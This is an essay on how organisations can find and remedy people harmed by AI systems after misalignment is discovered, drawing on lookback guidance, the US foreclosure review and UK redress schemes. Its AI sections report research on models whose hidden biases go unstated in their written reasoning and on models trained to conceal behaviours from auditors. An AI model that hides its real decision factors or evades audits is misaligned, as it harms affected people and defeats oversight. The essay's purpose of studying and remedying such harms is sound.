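# Designing AI deployments so that past harms can be found and remedied after misalignment is discovered

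## What a lookback is and why AI harm may surface late

A lookback is a systematic review of past decisions, carried out after somebody discovers a fault in how they were made, to find the people the fault harmed. Suppose a benefits agency has used a language model for four years to screen claims. The model recommends payment or refusal, and caseworkers usually follow its recommendation. In the fifth year, a researcher runs a kind of test that did not exist when the agency bought the system. The test shows that the model has been more likely to recommend refusal when an applicant writes in informal English, although nobody asked it to. By then the agency has processed 400,000 claims, most of them correctly, and it has to work out which decisions were wrong and remedy them.

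Hospitals and financial firms already have written procedures for this. HSE's *Guideline for Conducting a Look-back Review* (2022), which binds Ireland's public health service, covers cases where a number of people may have been exposed to the same hazard, such as a faulty batch of vaccine or a run of misread scans, and someone must find out whether it harmed any of them. NSW Health's *Lookback* (2023), the equivalent policy in the Australian state of New South Wales, gives "traceability" as another name for the process and lists information technology systems among the possible triggers. Both policies start with everyone exposed, because nobody yet knows who was harmed. This larger group is called the affected population, and it includes every case the faulty process touched, whether or not it caused harm. In the benefits example, the affected population is all 400,000 claims.

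### The steps, and the records they need

The agency has to stop the process, list the affected population, find the harmed cases, establish what should have happened in each, repair the damage, and show that the work is finished. Every step depends on records that the agency may not have kept.

Stopping one model in one office is easy. A larger agency needs an inventory of which version ran where and when, or it may switch off the current model and leave an older copy running in a regional office. It also has to halt the consequences of the model's decisions. ASIC's *Consumer remediation* (2022), the Australian financial regulator's guide for the firms it licenses, tells lenders to hold back default notices and enforcement while a review is open if their own failure may have put the borrower in arrears. A benefits agency would similarly suspend debt collection. The agency also has to stop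 deleting records that the review may need. ASIC wants firms to secure their evidence as early as possible, before automatic routines erase it.

To list the people affected, the agency needs a register that links each claim to a person, a date and a model version. HSE gives everyone on the list a unique number, tracks it through all the later stages, and checks the list against death records. The start date can be hard to determine. In one of ASIC's illustrations, a firm learns that an adviser has been recommending unsuitable investments. It samples his files for each year from 2014 to 2022, finds nothing wrong before 2018, and reviews from 2018 onwards. ASIC also rejects relying on people to put themselves on the list. In another illustration, a firm proposes to write to overcharged customers and ask whether they would like a refund, knowing that fewer would then get one.

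Reviewers need decision records to find the harmed cases. Each record stores the inputs, system version, output and resulting action for one case. For an AI agent that takes many actions in a row, the fuller equivalent is a transcript, which includes the agent's instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Reviewers judge each record against written criteria, which HSE wants to be specific enough that all reviewers apply them the same way. ASIC warns that where there are signs that an adviser misled people, reviewers should look beyond the file and check whether what it describes really happened. This warning is directly relevant to AI.

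The reviewer must then work out what should have happened. ASIC's guiding principle is to return people as closely as possible to the position they would have been in without the failure, which requires reconstructing a decision that was never made. For a benefit claim, the reviewer needs the eligibility rules in force on the day and the applicant's own documents. The model's summary of those documents is not enough, because it may reflect the same fault. If the documents are gone, the agency needs a presumption, which is a set rule for deciding a case when evidence is missing. ASIC describes a bank that could not tell which customers had received the benefits of a package they had paid for. The bank assumed that none had and compensated them all for the cost of the package.

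Remediation means putting things right for harmed people or organisations, through correction, refund, compensation, retrial, notice or repair. ASIC also uses the word for the investigation, but the narrower sense is more useful because an organisation can investigate thoroughly and remedy nothing. Remediation requires current contact and payment details, and a record of where each decision was sent. In one of ASIC's fictional examples, a lender fails to credit some repayments and reports the borrowers to a credit bureau as behind. One borrower then fails to get a car loan and has to put off starting a job. Refunding her late fees would not correct the bureau's file, so the lender must also know what it sent to whom.

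The last step, closing the review, uses records that the lookback itself produces. HSE lets a review close once staff have reviewed everyone on the list, referred anyone who needs treatment to the right service, and written to each person with the outcome, so that every number in the register has a result beside it. Closing can be provisional, since ASIC expects firms to widen the scope if the file review finds a second fault, and to consider whether closed matters need another look.

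ASIC and HSE differ on when to begin a lookback. ASIC requires a remediation, scaled to the problem, whenever a firm's failure may have caused loss. HSE is more reluctant because it considers look-back reviews high in volume, complexity and cost, and worries that they draw resources from current patients. It wants one only where there is some way to reduce the harm. Refused benefits easily meet HSE's test because the agency can still pay them. Some harms from AI agents, such as a leaked document, will be harder to undo.

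### How often AI harm leads to remedy

Few known AI harms are repaired. Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,060 reported AI incidents and classified the responses under four goals: acknowledging the harm, attributing responsibility, providing a remedy, and reforming the system or the rules around it. Acknowledgement was the most common. The responsible party made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%), but these statements included denials and justifications as well as apologies. Investigations followed in 357 incidents (34%), most often by a regulator or other public body, and legal action in 176 (17%). Developers changed the system's design in 112 (11%).

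The study counts both penalties, which appeared in 114 incidents, and compensation, which appeared in 65, as remedies. A fine paid to a regulator doesn't repair anyone's loss, so the relevant figure for remediation is the 6% of incidents that led to compensation. Even that overstates remediation, because an incident counts if any harmed person received anything. The compensated cases range from a Milan court's award of €3,800 to one entrepreneur over Google's autocomplete suggestions to $10.5 million in relief from a background-check company and its subsidiary over inaccurate reports.

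The figure could also err in the other direction, because a company that quietly refunds its customers may leave no public trace. But the data include only harms that somebody noticed and reported. They would miss a fault that no claimant can see from her own refusal letter, and harms from such faults seem unlikely to be remedied more often.

### Misalignment and ordinary error

Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims or dispositions its developer or operator did not intend. An ordinary error is a one-off failure at the intended task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, distinguishes the two by what the system knows. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, but it is misaligned if it knowingly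 causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper is about harms far larger than a refused benefit claim, but it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias learned in training. By that definition, the benefits model is misaligned even though it never planned to cause harm.

Some people would reserve the word "misalignment" for deception and scheming. The definition matters less for a lookback, because the agency owes a wrongly refused claimant the same money either way. But she is harder to find when the fault was a disposition of the model, because a disposition leaves no mark on the file that a query could search for. If the software had instead read dates in the American order, an engineer who understood the fault could query the database for every claim with an ambiguous date and settle each one by recalculating it.

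Harm from an AI system may surface late because it appears only in some settings. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender and asked whether to interview the candidate. The models showed little bias in a bare test that included an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, even though the instruction against bias was still in place. A buyer who ran only the bare test would have approved these models, and the bias would have appeared only once they were in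 use.

Individual decisions can also look sound. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One experiment used versions of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A caseworker who read only one of those files would have found a competent explanation and no reason to investigate. Where the decision flipped, the model's written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

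The effects are also small. In the hiring task they ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, so the great majority of candidates would have received the same answer without the bias. Small effects are easy to overclaim. For about a third of the biases the method flagged, the 95% confidence interval includes zero, so an agency would want a second test before it reopened four years of claims.

Harm can also surface late because the tools for finding it improve. Earlier bias tests mostly checked categories that researchers had chosen in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read a few dozen inputs and propose factors that might matter. They then generated paired versions of each case, with and without each factor, and kept the factors that changed the tested model's decisions but did not appear in its stated reasons. This method found the familiar gender and race biases, as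 well as some that earlier manual work had not covered, such as biases related to Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. An operator with complete records could still have not known to look for these.

Asking the model about its behaviour is no substitute for a lookback. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models that were trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess them when questioned. An automated investigator's success depended heavily on the training method, and models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to expose than models that learned it from demonstrations. Deliberately planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But nobody knows beforehand how a real fault arose, so a clean audit in the first year gives little reassurance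 that no fault will surface by the fourth.

The financial guidance from ASIC assumes that a firm with adequate systems will catch its failures promptly, which is fair for a miscalculated fee but does not hold where the means of detection arrives years after the decisions. ASIC concludes that a review should rarely have to reach back past the retention period, which is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it. When detection comes years later, the oldest records may already be gone.

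### How much harm, and to whom

Once a fault is known, the question of how much harm occurred is separate from the question of who suffered it, though the two are easily confused. According to ASIC, testing a sample of files can show the extent of a failure, but accurately determining who was affected may require a review of every file.

Suppose the agency draws a baseline sample (a random sample of the whole affected population) of 1,000 claims, and reviewers find that 40 were wrongly refused. The estimate is then 4%, or 16,000 of the 400,000 claims, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11,000 to 21,000. That is a decent basis for a budget, but the review has identified only 40 of the people affected. A more precise estimate would not identify the other 15,960 or so.

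The agency still needs the estimate to measure recall, the share of all truly harmed cases that its search for names finds. If it searches its records and confirms 10,000 wrongful refusals, its recall is about 63% on the central estimate, but could be as low as 48% or as high as 90% given the width of the interval. Without the estimate, the agency could not tell how many cases it had missed. The same is true of searches of AI transcripts, which OpenAI and Anthropic undertook in 2026.

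The sum above assumes that a reviewer can recognise a wrongful refusal, but with a disposition like the one in the loan experiment she often cannot. The 3.7 points there are a net figure. If n₊ applications win approval only with the sentence about a minority religion, and n₋ only without it, the effect is (n₊ − n₋)/2,500, so n₊ − n₋ is about 92. The number of applications whose answer changed is n₊ + n₋, which may be much larger. Some of those changes may be chance, if the model does not always give the same answer to the same input. The comparison also shows only that the sentence made a difference, not which answer was right.

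So the agency could be quite sure that its model had wrongly refused thousands of people but be unable to prove it for any one of them. It would then have to decide every refused claim again, or presume harm and pay people whom the model may not have harmed. Paying everyone the average loss is usually wrong because the people who lost most get too little. ASIC therefore accepts a mean or median only in limited circumstances, such as when losses vary little between people.

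## The US foreclosure review of 2011 to 2013

American bank regulators tried both reviewing cases individually and paying everyone in the same group of borrowers. In 2011 they ordered a review of individual mortgage files to find which borrowers had lost money through a lender's mistakes. In January 2013, with most of the files unfinished, they began replacing the review with payments to every borrower in the affected population.

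The companies under review were mortgage servicers, which collect payments on home loans and start foreclosure when a borrower falls behind. In September 2010, allegations emerged that staff at several servicers were signing foreclosure papers without checking them. Federal examiners inspected 14 large servicers that winter and found serious weaknesses. In April 2011, three regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued consent orders, which are enforcement orders that a company agrees to. Each order required the servicer to hire an outside consultant to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, and to compensate borrowers who had lost money because of its errors.

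The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Independent Foreclosure Review while it was running. According to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013), about 4.3 million borrowers were eligible. The regulators wanted the consultants to find as many harmed borrowers as possible and to treat similar borrowers alike at all 14 servicers. They also hoped to restore public confidence in the mortgage market.

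Borrowers could ask for a review, and they had submitted more than 510,000 requests by the end of 2012, after the regulators had extended the deadline three times. The consultants also selected about 300,000 files themselves, taking every file in a few high-risk groups, such as borrowers in bankruptcy, and samples from other groups. The total was more than 800,000 loans. Because requests kept arriving until the last day, the consultants did not know how much work they had until the review was nearly over.

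### What one file took

A loan file could hold 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages, including notes of conversations with the borrower, records of fees and payments, and papers from the foreclosure lawyers. Reviewers had to judge it against federal law, state foreclosure law and the rules for loan modifications, which are changes to a loan's terms that help a struggling borrower keep paying. One servicer had used 40 modification programmes in the two years under review.

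The consultants turned these rules into test questions, mostly with yes or no answers. One consultant told GAO that it had about 2,600 questions, and another had 16,000. A full review took as long as 50 hours. At that rate, reviewing all 800,000 files would have taken 40 million hours, or about 20,000 people working for a year. Many files needed less time because a borrower who made a specific complaint had only that complaint reviewed.

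The regulators wrote many of the rules while the reviewers were already at work. Between May 2011 and October 2012 they issued 29 joint pieces of guidance, and they repeatedly clarified the part on loan modifications. Each change could require new test questions, retraining and a second pass through files that reviewers had already finished. Regulators' staff told GAO that they had meant to refine the guidance as they learned. Some of that is unavoidable in a review of this size, but several of the late questions were basic and the regulators could have foreseen them.

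In March 2012, almost a year after the consent orders, the regulators told consultants to count a missing key document as an error by the servicer. This presumption settled who was at fault but not what the borrower should get, and the regulators asked consultants to wait for instructions on the remedy. The regulators had still not issued formal instructions by January 2013. In the meantime, some consultants put off their decisions, while others asked their law firms to look for precedents. The regulators had also left the amount of compensation to be decided case by case in 4 of 13 categories of harm, including foreclosure on someone protected by bankruptcy law.

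Similar borrowers could get different answers because each consultant wrote its own questions with its own lawyers, and the law firms often disagreed about what state law required. The regulators looked at some of the questions but did not compare them across servicers. They planned to check for consistency once the reviews were complete, when fixing any serious discrepancy would have meant reopening files. The servicers' systems also differed in how they showed, for example, that a borrower was up to date on a modified loan, so consultants could not use the same search at every servicer.

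### One sampling rule, two readings

The consent orders allowed sampling because nobody could read all 4.3 million files. A consultant would divide a servicer's loans into categories, such as foreclosures in a particular state, review some files from each, and look further where it found errors. In May 2011 the regulators told consultants to size these samples for 3 percent precision at 95 percent confidence, but did not say what error rate to assume. Eight of the 14 reviews assumed 0 percent, three assumed 3 percent, and three assumed 10 percent.

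GAO compared two of the plans, from firms it called Consultant A and Consultant B. Consultant A treated the 3% as a ceiling. It wanted to be 95% sure that the error rate in a category was below 3%, and it expected to find no errors at all. The sample size follows from a short calculation. If 3% of the files contain an error, a file drawn at random has a 97% chance of being clean, and the chance that n files are all clean is 0.97ⁿ. The sample is large enough once that chance falls to 5%:

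0.97ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 ≈ 98.4

That means 99 files. The OCC's sampling handbook approximates this with the Poisson distribution, which gives −ln 0.05 / 0.03 ≈ 99.9, so Consultant A reviewed 100 files per category.

Consultant B treated the 3% as a margin of error. It wanted to estimate the error rate to within 3 percentage points either way, and it expected a rate of about 10%. The usual formula for this is:

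n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.03, the formula gives a sample of about 384 files. The standard correction for a category of 10,000 loans reduces this to about 370, which matches GAO's approximate figure for Consultant B's sample. The sample size depends heavily on p. It rises to 1,067 files at 50%, the most cautious assumption, and falls to zero at 0%, so the formula is useless to a consultant who expects no errors.

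The two readings also led to different thresholds for reviewing more files. Consultant A would review more after a single error, because one error in 100 files puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 4.7%, well over its ceiling. Consultant B would do so only after five errors, because the top of its confidence interval is about 2.7% with four errors in 370 files and about 3.1% with five.

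That comparison is a little unfair to Consultant B, since two errors in 370 files is a lower rate than two in 100, so it is fairer to hold the true error rate fixed. If 1% of the files in a category contain an error, Consultant A has a 63% chance of reaching its trigger and Consultant B has a 31% chance. If the rate is 3%, both are almost certain to look further. The ambiguity therefore mattered most in categories with low error rates, which could still include many harmed people. One review had a category of as many as 50,000 loans, where a 1% error rate would mean 500 borrowers whose chance of further review depended on how the consultant had understood the word "precision".

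Consultant A's low trigger protected borrowers better, but its small samples made it harder to find patterns in the errors. The first round was meant to find those patterns to guide a second round, and one or two errors are rarely enough to show one. A consultant with so few errors would have had to keep sampling the same category until it had enough to study. GAO thought that larger first samples might have been quicker overall.

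Regulators' staff said the plans differed because the servicers had different loans and data systems. Those differences explain why the categories varied, but not why one instruction had two meanings. OCC staff acknowledged that they had approved the plans before noticing that consultants were using different expected error rates.

### Knowing when to stop

The consultants were supposed to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, but the regulators had no way to tell how close they came to doing so. GAO argued that a baseline sample of each servicer's eligible loans would have let the regulators judge this. The regulators never asked for such a sample. Most consultants planned one anyway, of about 100 to 6,500 loans, but did not design it to measure harm.

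A small baseline sample gives only a rough estimate of how many borrowers were harmed. In a GAO example with 100,000 loans, about 2% of the sampled files contain an error. If reviewers found two errors in a sample of 100, the estimated number of harmed borrowers would range from 240 to 7,040. If they found eight in a sample of 370, it would range from 940 to 4,220.

Suppose the consultant's search has found 900 harmed borrowers. On the first estimate, that may be anywhere from 13% to all of them. On the second, the search's recall is between 21% and 96%, which is still too wide a range to act on. A sample of 6,500 with the same error rate would narrow the estimated number of harmed borrowers to roughly 1,700 to 2,400. Recall would then be between 38% and 53%, and the regulator could tell the consultant to keep looking.

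The regulators answered that they had designed the sampling to find concentrations of errors, not to measure an error rate. GAO replied that one design could do both. GAO seems right, given the regulators' own goal of finding as many people as possible.

Federal Reserve staff expected consultants to keep reviewing until the sampling found no more errors. This sounds thorough, but a clean sample is weak evidence. By the calculation above, 100 clean files show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 3% of 50,000 loans is 1,500 borrowers. (To show that a harm affects fewer than one case in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean files.)

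Repeated sampling makes the result less reliable, because each new sample is another chance to stop by luck. If 1% of the files in a category contain an error, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A consultant who keeps drawing samples until one has no errors will stop after fewer than three samples on average. In a category of 50,000 loans, the consultant will have found about three of the 500 harmed borrowers.

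The consultants would have done better than this, because they planned to search for patterns. If several errors involved the same foreclosure lawyer, for instance, they could review that lawyer's other cases. But when such a search stops finding errors, the consultant has exhausted only that pattern, and there may be other errors in categories that nobody thought to examine. GAO's analysis of a federal loan modification programme found that Hispanic and Asian borrowers were more likely than comparable white borrowers to have a trial modification cancelled for missing documents. GAO could not tell whether servicers' errors were the cause. Still, the regulators' suggested list of high-risk categories included none based on borrowers' demographics.

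The regulators negotiated an end to most of the reviews before any consultant had submitted a plan for the second round, so nobody learned how well that round would have worked.

### Who chose and paid the reviewers

Each servicer proposed and paid its own consultant. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* (2014) defends this arrangement on the grounds that outside consultants kept servicers from reviewing their own decisions and that regulators had to approve each consultant. Candidates had to describe their expertise and staffing and list all their previous work for the servicer. The Federal Reserve would reject a firm that had helped to develop, improve or review that servicer's mortgage servicing policies, because the firm might be assessing its own work.

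These checks were useful, but they still allowed a servicer to hire a firm that had advised it on other matters. The consultant also still had an interest in pleasing the servicer, which would have to compensate borrowers for the harm the consultant found and could decide whether to hire it again. The vetting did not always work either, and in May 2012 the OCC dismissed one consultant over concerns about its independence.

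It is hard to say whether any of this affected the findings. By the end of 2012, reviewers had found financial harm in 0.6% of finished files at one servicer and 23.9% at another. Lenient reviewing could explain this gap, but so could real differences between the servicers, different test questions, or a different choice of which files to finish first. Outsiders could not investigate because the regulators redacted the consultants' contracts before publishing them and withheld the test questions, which the OCC said contained proprietary and supervisory information.

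### Payment without findings of harm

By August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a second audit, reports that at the servicers that settled first, consultants had finished about 14% of the planned files by December. With more than 739,000 files planned, that is roughly 100,000 finished files at some $16,000 each. This figure is rough because the consultants had also partly reviewed many other files, and the cost and the file count come from different months. The consultants projected that finishing the reviews would cost at least another $2 billion. The OCC estimated that harmed borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion. On those numbers, finding the harmed borrowers would have cost about three times as much as compensating them.

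The Federal Reserve gave two main reasons for stopping. The reviews needed much more time, although the borrowers had been in foreclosure more than two years earlier, and the consultants' reports had not revealed "widespread financial injury". The first reason is good, but the second is weaker because 6.5% of the finished files did show financial harm. The affected population was by then about 4.4 million borrowers, so the same rate would mean 286,000 people were harmed. The true number could be much higher or lower because the finished files were not a random sample.

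In January 2013 the regulators announced agreements with 11 of the original 14 servicers and with two companies that had later received similar orders. Two more servicers settled that summer, and only OneWest continued its review. The 15 that settled agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash, an average of just under $900 per borrower, and to provide $6 billion in foreclosure prevention, such as loan modifications.

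At 14 of the 15 servicers, borrowers received payments without anyone having to decide whether they had suffered harm. The servicer used facts in its computer system, such as whether it had refused a loan modification, to place each borrower in the highest of 11 categories that fitted. Evans (2013) pointed out in *Foreclosure Review*, a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that the file review could have compensated a borrower for several kinds of harm, but the new scheme paid for only one category. Most payments were between $300 and $125,000. The largest group, 29% of borrowers, received $300 or $500 each, and about 1,200 people received the maximum.

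The scheme was fast. The payment administrator sent 89% of the cheques in April 2013, but the OCC had expected the file reviews to take another one to two years. By January 2014, recipients had cashed about 81% of the cheques.

It was also imprecise in the way ASIC warns average payments can be. A borrower who lost her home after the servicer refused to modify her loan received $3,000, or $6,000 if she had asked for a review. The amount was the same whether the refusal was wrongful or proper. Her letter did not include her category, and she could not appeal. She kept her right to sue, which was the regulators' reason for not setting up an appeals process.

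Poor records also distorted the payments. At least 5 of the first 13 servicers lacked the data to place some of their borrowers in the correct category. The regulators told these servicers to use the highest category they could not rule out, which affected about 74% of borrowers at one servicer.

GAO illustrated the effect with a hypothetical borrower who had lost his home to foreclosure. A law restricting foreclosure on service members covered him, but his servicer had not broken it. One servicer would have put him in the military category by default and paid him $125,000. A second, whose consultant had checked the military files, would have found no breach and paid him $300. A third would also have checked the files, but would have lacked reliable data for the later steps and paid him $3,000.

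Each servicer had agreed to pay a fixed total, so a generous payment to a borrower whose records were missing could mean less for others. Federal Reserve staff thought this effect was minimal because few borrowers were involved. It seems fair for a company to bear the cost of its own missing records, and a presumption in the borrower's favor works better when the company has to add money for each case it cannot document.

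### Was $3.9 billion the right amount?

The OCC went into the negotiations with two estimates. One was that servicers would save about $2.9 billion by ending the review, made up of $2 billion in consultants' fees and an estimated $859 million they had reserved for compensation. The other was that compensation would come to $1.2 billion, assuming that 6.5% of borrowers had been harmed. The OCC did not test how much either estimate would change if its assumptions were wrong, but GAO later did.

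| Assumption | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Reviews take 4 more months | $1.6 billion |
| Reviews take 9 more months | $2.6 billion |
| Reviews take 13 more months | $3.3 billion |
| Reviews take 24 more months | $5.4 billion |
| 0.6% of borrowers harmed | $0.3 billion |
| 4.8% of borrowers harmed | $1.0 billion |
| 23.9% of borrowers harmed | $3.7 billion |
| Cash payment agreed | $3.9 billion |

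The first four rows include both fees and reserves, and the next three cover compensation alone. GAO also tried different assumptions about how borrowers would fall into the payment categories, which gave estimates of $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. It concluded that the agreed amount was generally within a reasonable range.

The 24-month estimate is the exception, and OCC's own staff told GAO that two more years or longer was a likely scenario. If the reviews had taken that long, finishing them would have cost the servicers about $1.5 billion more than the settlement did. This suggests that the regulators could have asked for more, though borrowers didn't necessarily lose $1.5 billion, because most of the $5.4 billion would have gone to consultants.

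The comparison with expected compensation looks more favorable. Even if every servicer had matched the highest harm rate, compensation would have been slightly below $3.9 billion. These harm rates are unreliable, though, because the file reviews were incomplete. The servicer with the 23.9% rate had finished 57% of its files, the one with the 0.6% rate had finished 22%, and another had finished none.

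The consultant for EverBank, one of the servicers that settled in the summer, had completed the first round of file reviews, so the OCC based EverBank's payment on the findings. EverBank paid more than it would have owed under the formula used for the others, which was based on each servicer's share of eligible borrowers. Other servicers might also have paid more if their reviews had been finished, though one small servicer is weak evidence for this.

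Even when the total paid is sufficient, the people who were harmed can also be poorly compensated. If 6.5% of borrowers had been harmed and had received average payments, they would have got about $250 million in total, against an estimated $1.2 billion owed. Harmed borrowers probably did better than that, because the payment categories gave more money to those in more serious situations. How much better is unknown, because the settlement ended the work that would have identified them.

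The $6 billion in foreclosure prevention does little to close the gap. The regulators negotiated this figure without any analysis, and a servicer that modified a loan could count the whole unpaid balance towards its target, however little the borrower saved. Four of seven servicers told GAO they expected to meet their targets with what they were already doing. Servicers could also give the help to any of their borrowers, and many of the borrowers from 2009 and 2010 had already lost their homes.

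Regulators' staff told GAO they could not have done much analysis with so few files finished. GAO accepted that the data were limited but said better methods were available, and testing a few assumptions would have cost little compared with a $3.9 billion settlement. In its formal reply in April 2014, the Federal Reserve quoted GAO's finding that the amount was reasonable and stressed that borrowers had been paid sooner than they would have been under the file reviews. By then, borrowers had cashed more than 3.6 million cheques, worth over $3.2 billion. The OCC said it would consider publishing more about how servicers had sorted borrowers into categories.

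### The servicer that went bankrupt

The settlements gave one of the remaining servicers an argument for escaping its review. GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial's mortgage subsidiary, had entered bankruptcy in May 2012 with its review unfinished. In February 2013 it asked the bankruptcy court to declare that its duty to carry out the review was a general unsecured claim, an ordinary debt with no property pledged against it, which a bankrupt company often pays only in part. It also asked the court to rule that the automatic stay, which protects a bankrupt company from most efforts to collect, stopped regulators from enforcing the review.

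According to GAO, GMAC's motion relied on the agreements that regulators had just made with other servicers. Those servicers had replaced their reviews with payments, so GMAC argued that its own obligation could also be given a dollar value. The regulators had settled to pay borrowers sooner, but GMAC used those settlements to argue that its borrowers should wait to be paid along with its other creditors.

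In July 2013 the Federal Reserve replaced GMAC's review with a payment agreement similar to the others. In January 2014 about 232,000 borrowers began receiving payments totaling $230 million. If GMAC had won its motion, the cost of searching for harmed borrowers would have competed with the company's other debts for whatever money was left.

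## Mis-sold insurance and car loans in the United Kingdom

British lenders have had to answer for sales much older than the foreclosures the American servicers reviewed, which were two or three years old. By then, the lenders had routinely deleted many of the records. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, came to oversee two programmes, one over payment protection insurance and one over commission on car loans.

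### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Banks sold it with loans, credit cards and mortgages, sometimes to people whose circumstances made them ineligible to claim or who did not know they were buying it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimated that up to 64 million policies were sold, some in the 1970s.

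Redress relied mainly on customers complaining to the firm. If the firm rejected a complaint, the customer could take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms free of charge.

By then many sales files no longer existed. In its rules, the regulator told firms not to hold missing paperwork against a customer, and not to reject her account just because she had signed the forms. If the sale was seriously flawed, the firm had to presume that she would not otherwise have bought the policy, unless it had evidence that she would have. The ombudsman worked out what had probably happened from her recollection, her circumstances at the time and the firm's standard sales documents from the period. But if the bank had no trace of a policy and she had no statement listing the premiums, her complaint usually failed because she could not show that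 she had ever had one.

The FCA set a deadline of 29 August 2019 for complaints and advertised it for two years. By its count, firms paid £38.3 billion between January 2011 and the end of 2019. That is well over ten times the cash in the American foreclosure settlement, but it doesn't measure recall because it excludes people who had a claim but never made it.

PPI litigation also helped establish the legal basis for the car loan cases. In 2014, the Supreme Court held in *Plevin v Paragon* that a lender had treated a borrower unfairly by not telling her that about 72% of what she paid for her insurance was commission. The FCA then had firms refund undisclosed commission above half of the price. Car buyers later relied on the same part of the Consumer Credit Act as the borrower in *Plevin*.

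### Commission on car loans

British car dealers often arrange their buyers' loans, and the lender pays them commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could choose the interest rate within a range and earned more for a higher rate. The FCA banned these arrangements in January 2021, but only for new loans.

In October 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that dealers needed a customer's informed consent to any commission, which exposed lenders to claims on a huge number of loans. The Supreme Court overturned most of that ruling on 1 August 2025. The three linked cases were *Hopcraft*, *Johnson* and *Wrench*, according to *Motor finance redress*, a guide by the law firm Macfarlanes. Only Mr Johnson won, because the court found his relationship with the lender unfair. His dealer's commission was 55% of the total cost of his credit and a quarter of the sum he borrowed, and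 no one had clearly told him that the lender had first refusal on the dealer's customers.

The FCA proposed an industry-wide scheme that October. In its consultation paper, it estimated that firms had sold 32.5 million motor finance agreements between April 2007 and October 2024. On 30 March 2026 it published final rules that narrowed eligibility. The average payments below come from S&W's *The motor finance redress scheme's final form* (2026), an accounting firm's summary. The other estimates come from the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), a briefing for analysts.

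| | Proposal, October 2025 | Final rules, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible agreements | 14.2 million | 12.1 million |
| Expected take-up | 85% | 75% |
| Expected redress | £8.2 billion | £7.5 billion |
| Other costs to firms | £2.8 billion | £1.6 billion |
| Total cost to firms | £11 billion | £9.1 billion |
| Average payment | about £700 | £829 |

On the final figures, lenders would spend about 21p on administration for every pound of redress. Finishing the American file reviews would have cost about three dollars for every dollar of compensation. The British figure is only a forecast, but a large gap is plausible because British lenders mostly apply presumptions and formulas, while American consultants worked through thousands of test questions.

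British lenders also assess their own cases, which saves the fees of outside consultants but makes the assessments less independent. The FCA can take over from a lender that fails to do the work, and a borrower who disagrees with the result can go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman then decides what the borrower should have received under the scheme's rules, not what would be fair in general.

### When the file is missing

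The FCA wrote separate rules for loans made before and after April 2014. The older loans are harder to document, and the FCA's *Motor Finance Commission Consumer Redress Scheme (2007-2014) Instrument 2026* (2026) sets out what a lender must do about them.

A loan qualifies only if it had a discretionary commission arrangement, a high commission, or a tie between the lender and the dealer. A commission counts as high if it was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and at least 10% of the amount borrowed. A tie obliged the dealer to send customers only to that lender or to give it first refusal.

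To find out, the lender starts with its agreements with the dealer and its payment records. If these are missing, it may make reasonable assumptions from other evidence, such as similar customers' files, spreadsheets, board minutes or template documents, as long as it checks that they date from the right period. If a lender agreed the same commission terms for all of a dealer's customers, one surviving contract can settle the point for thousands of loans, even if the other customers' files are lost. Similarly, one record of an AI system's settings could cover every case it handled.

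If the lender still cannot tell, it must ask the dealer. The dealer must search its systems thoroughly and either supply the records or confirm that it has none. If the dealer does not reply within a month, the lender must ask again and allow another 14 days.

When all of this fails, a borrower who has complained receives a letter provisionally refusing her redress. The letter must summarise the lender's search, and she has at least a month to object and send any evidence she has kept, such as the loan agreement or the dealer's paperwork. If her evidence conflicts with equally relevant evidence from the lender, the lender must accept hers unless it can show a clear reason not to. If she has no evidence to send, she gets no redress. The rules require this letter only for people who have complained, so a borrower who has not complained may never learn that her lender searched for her records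 and could not find them.

Once the lender has found one of the three features, it must presume that nobody adequately disclosed that feature to the borrower, so missing evidence now counts against the lender. To rebut the presumption, the lender needs either a document containing the right information and good reason to think the borrower saw it before signing, or general records showing that customers like her were probably told. Small print saying that the dealer "may" receive commission is not enough for a discretionary arrangement.

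If disclosure was inadequate, the lender must presume that the relationship was unfair and that the unfairness cost the borrower money. It can rebut the presumption of unfairness by showing, for instance, that the borrower worked in motor finance and could be expected to know how commission worked. It can sometimes rebut the presumption of loss by showing that the dealer could not have got the borrower a lower rate from another lender. It cannot use that defence when the undisclosed feature was discretionary commission.

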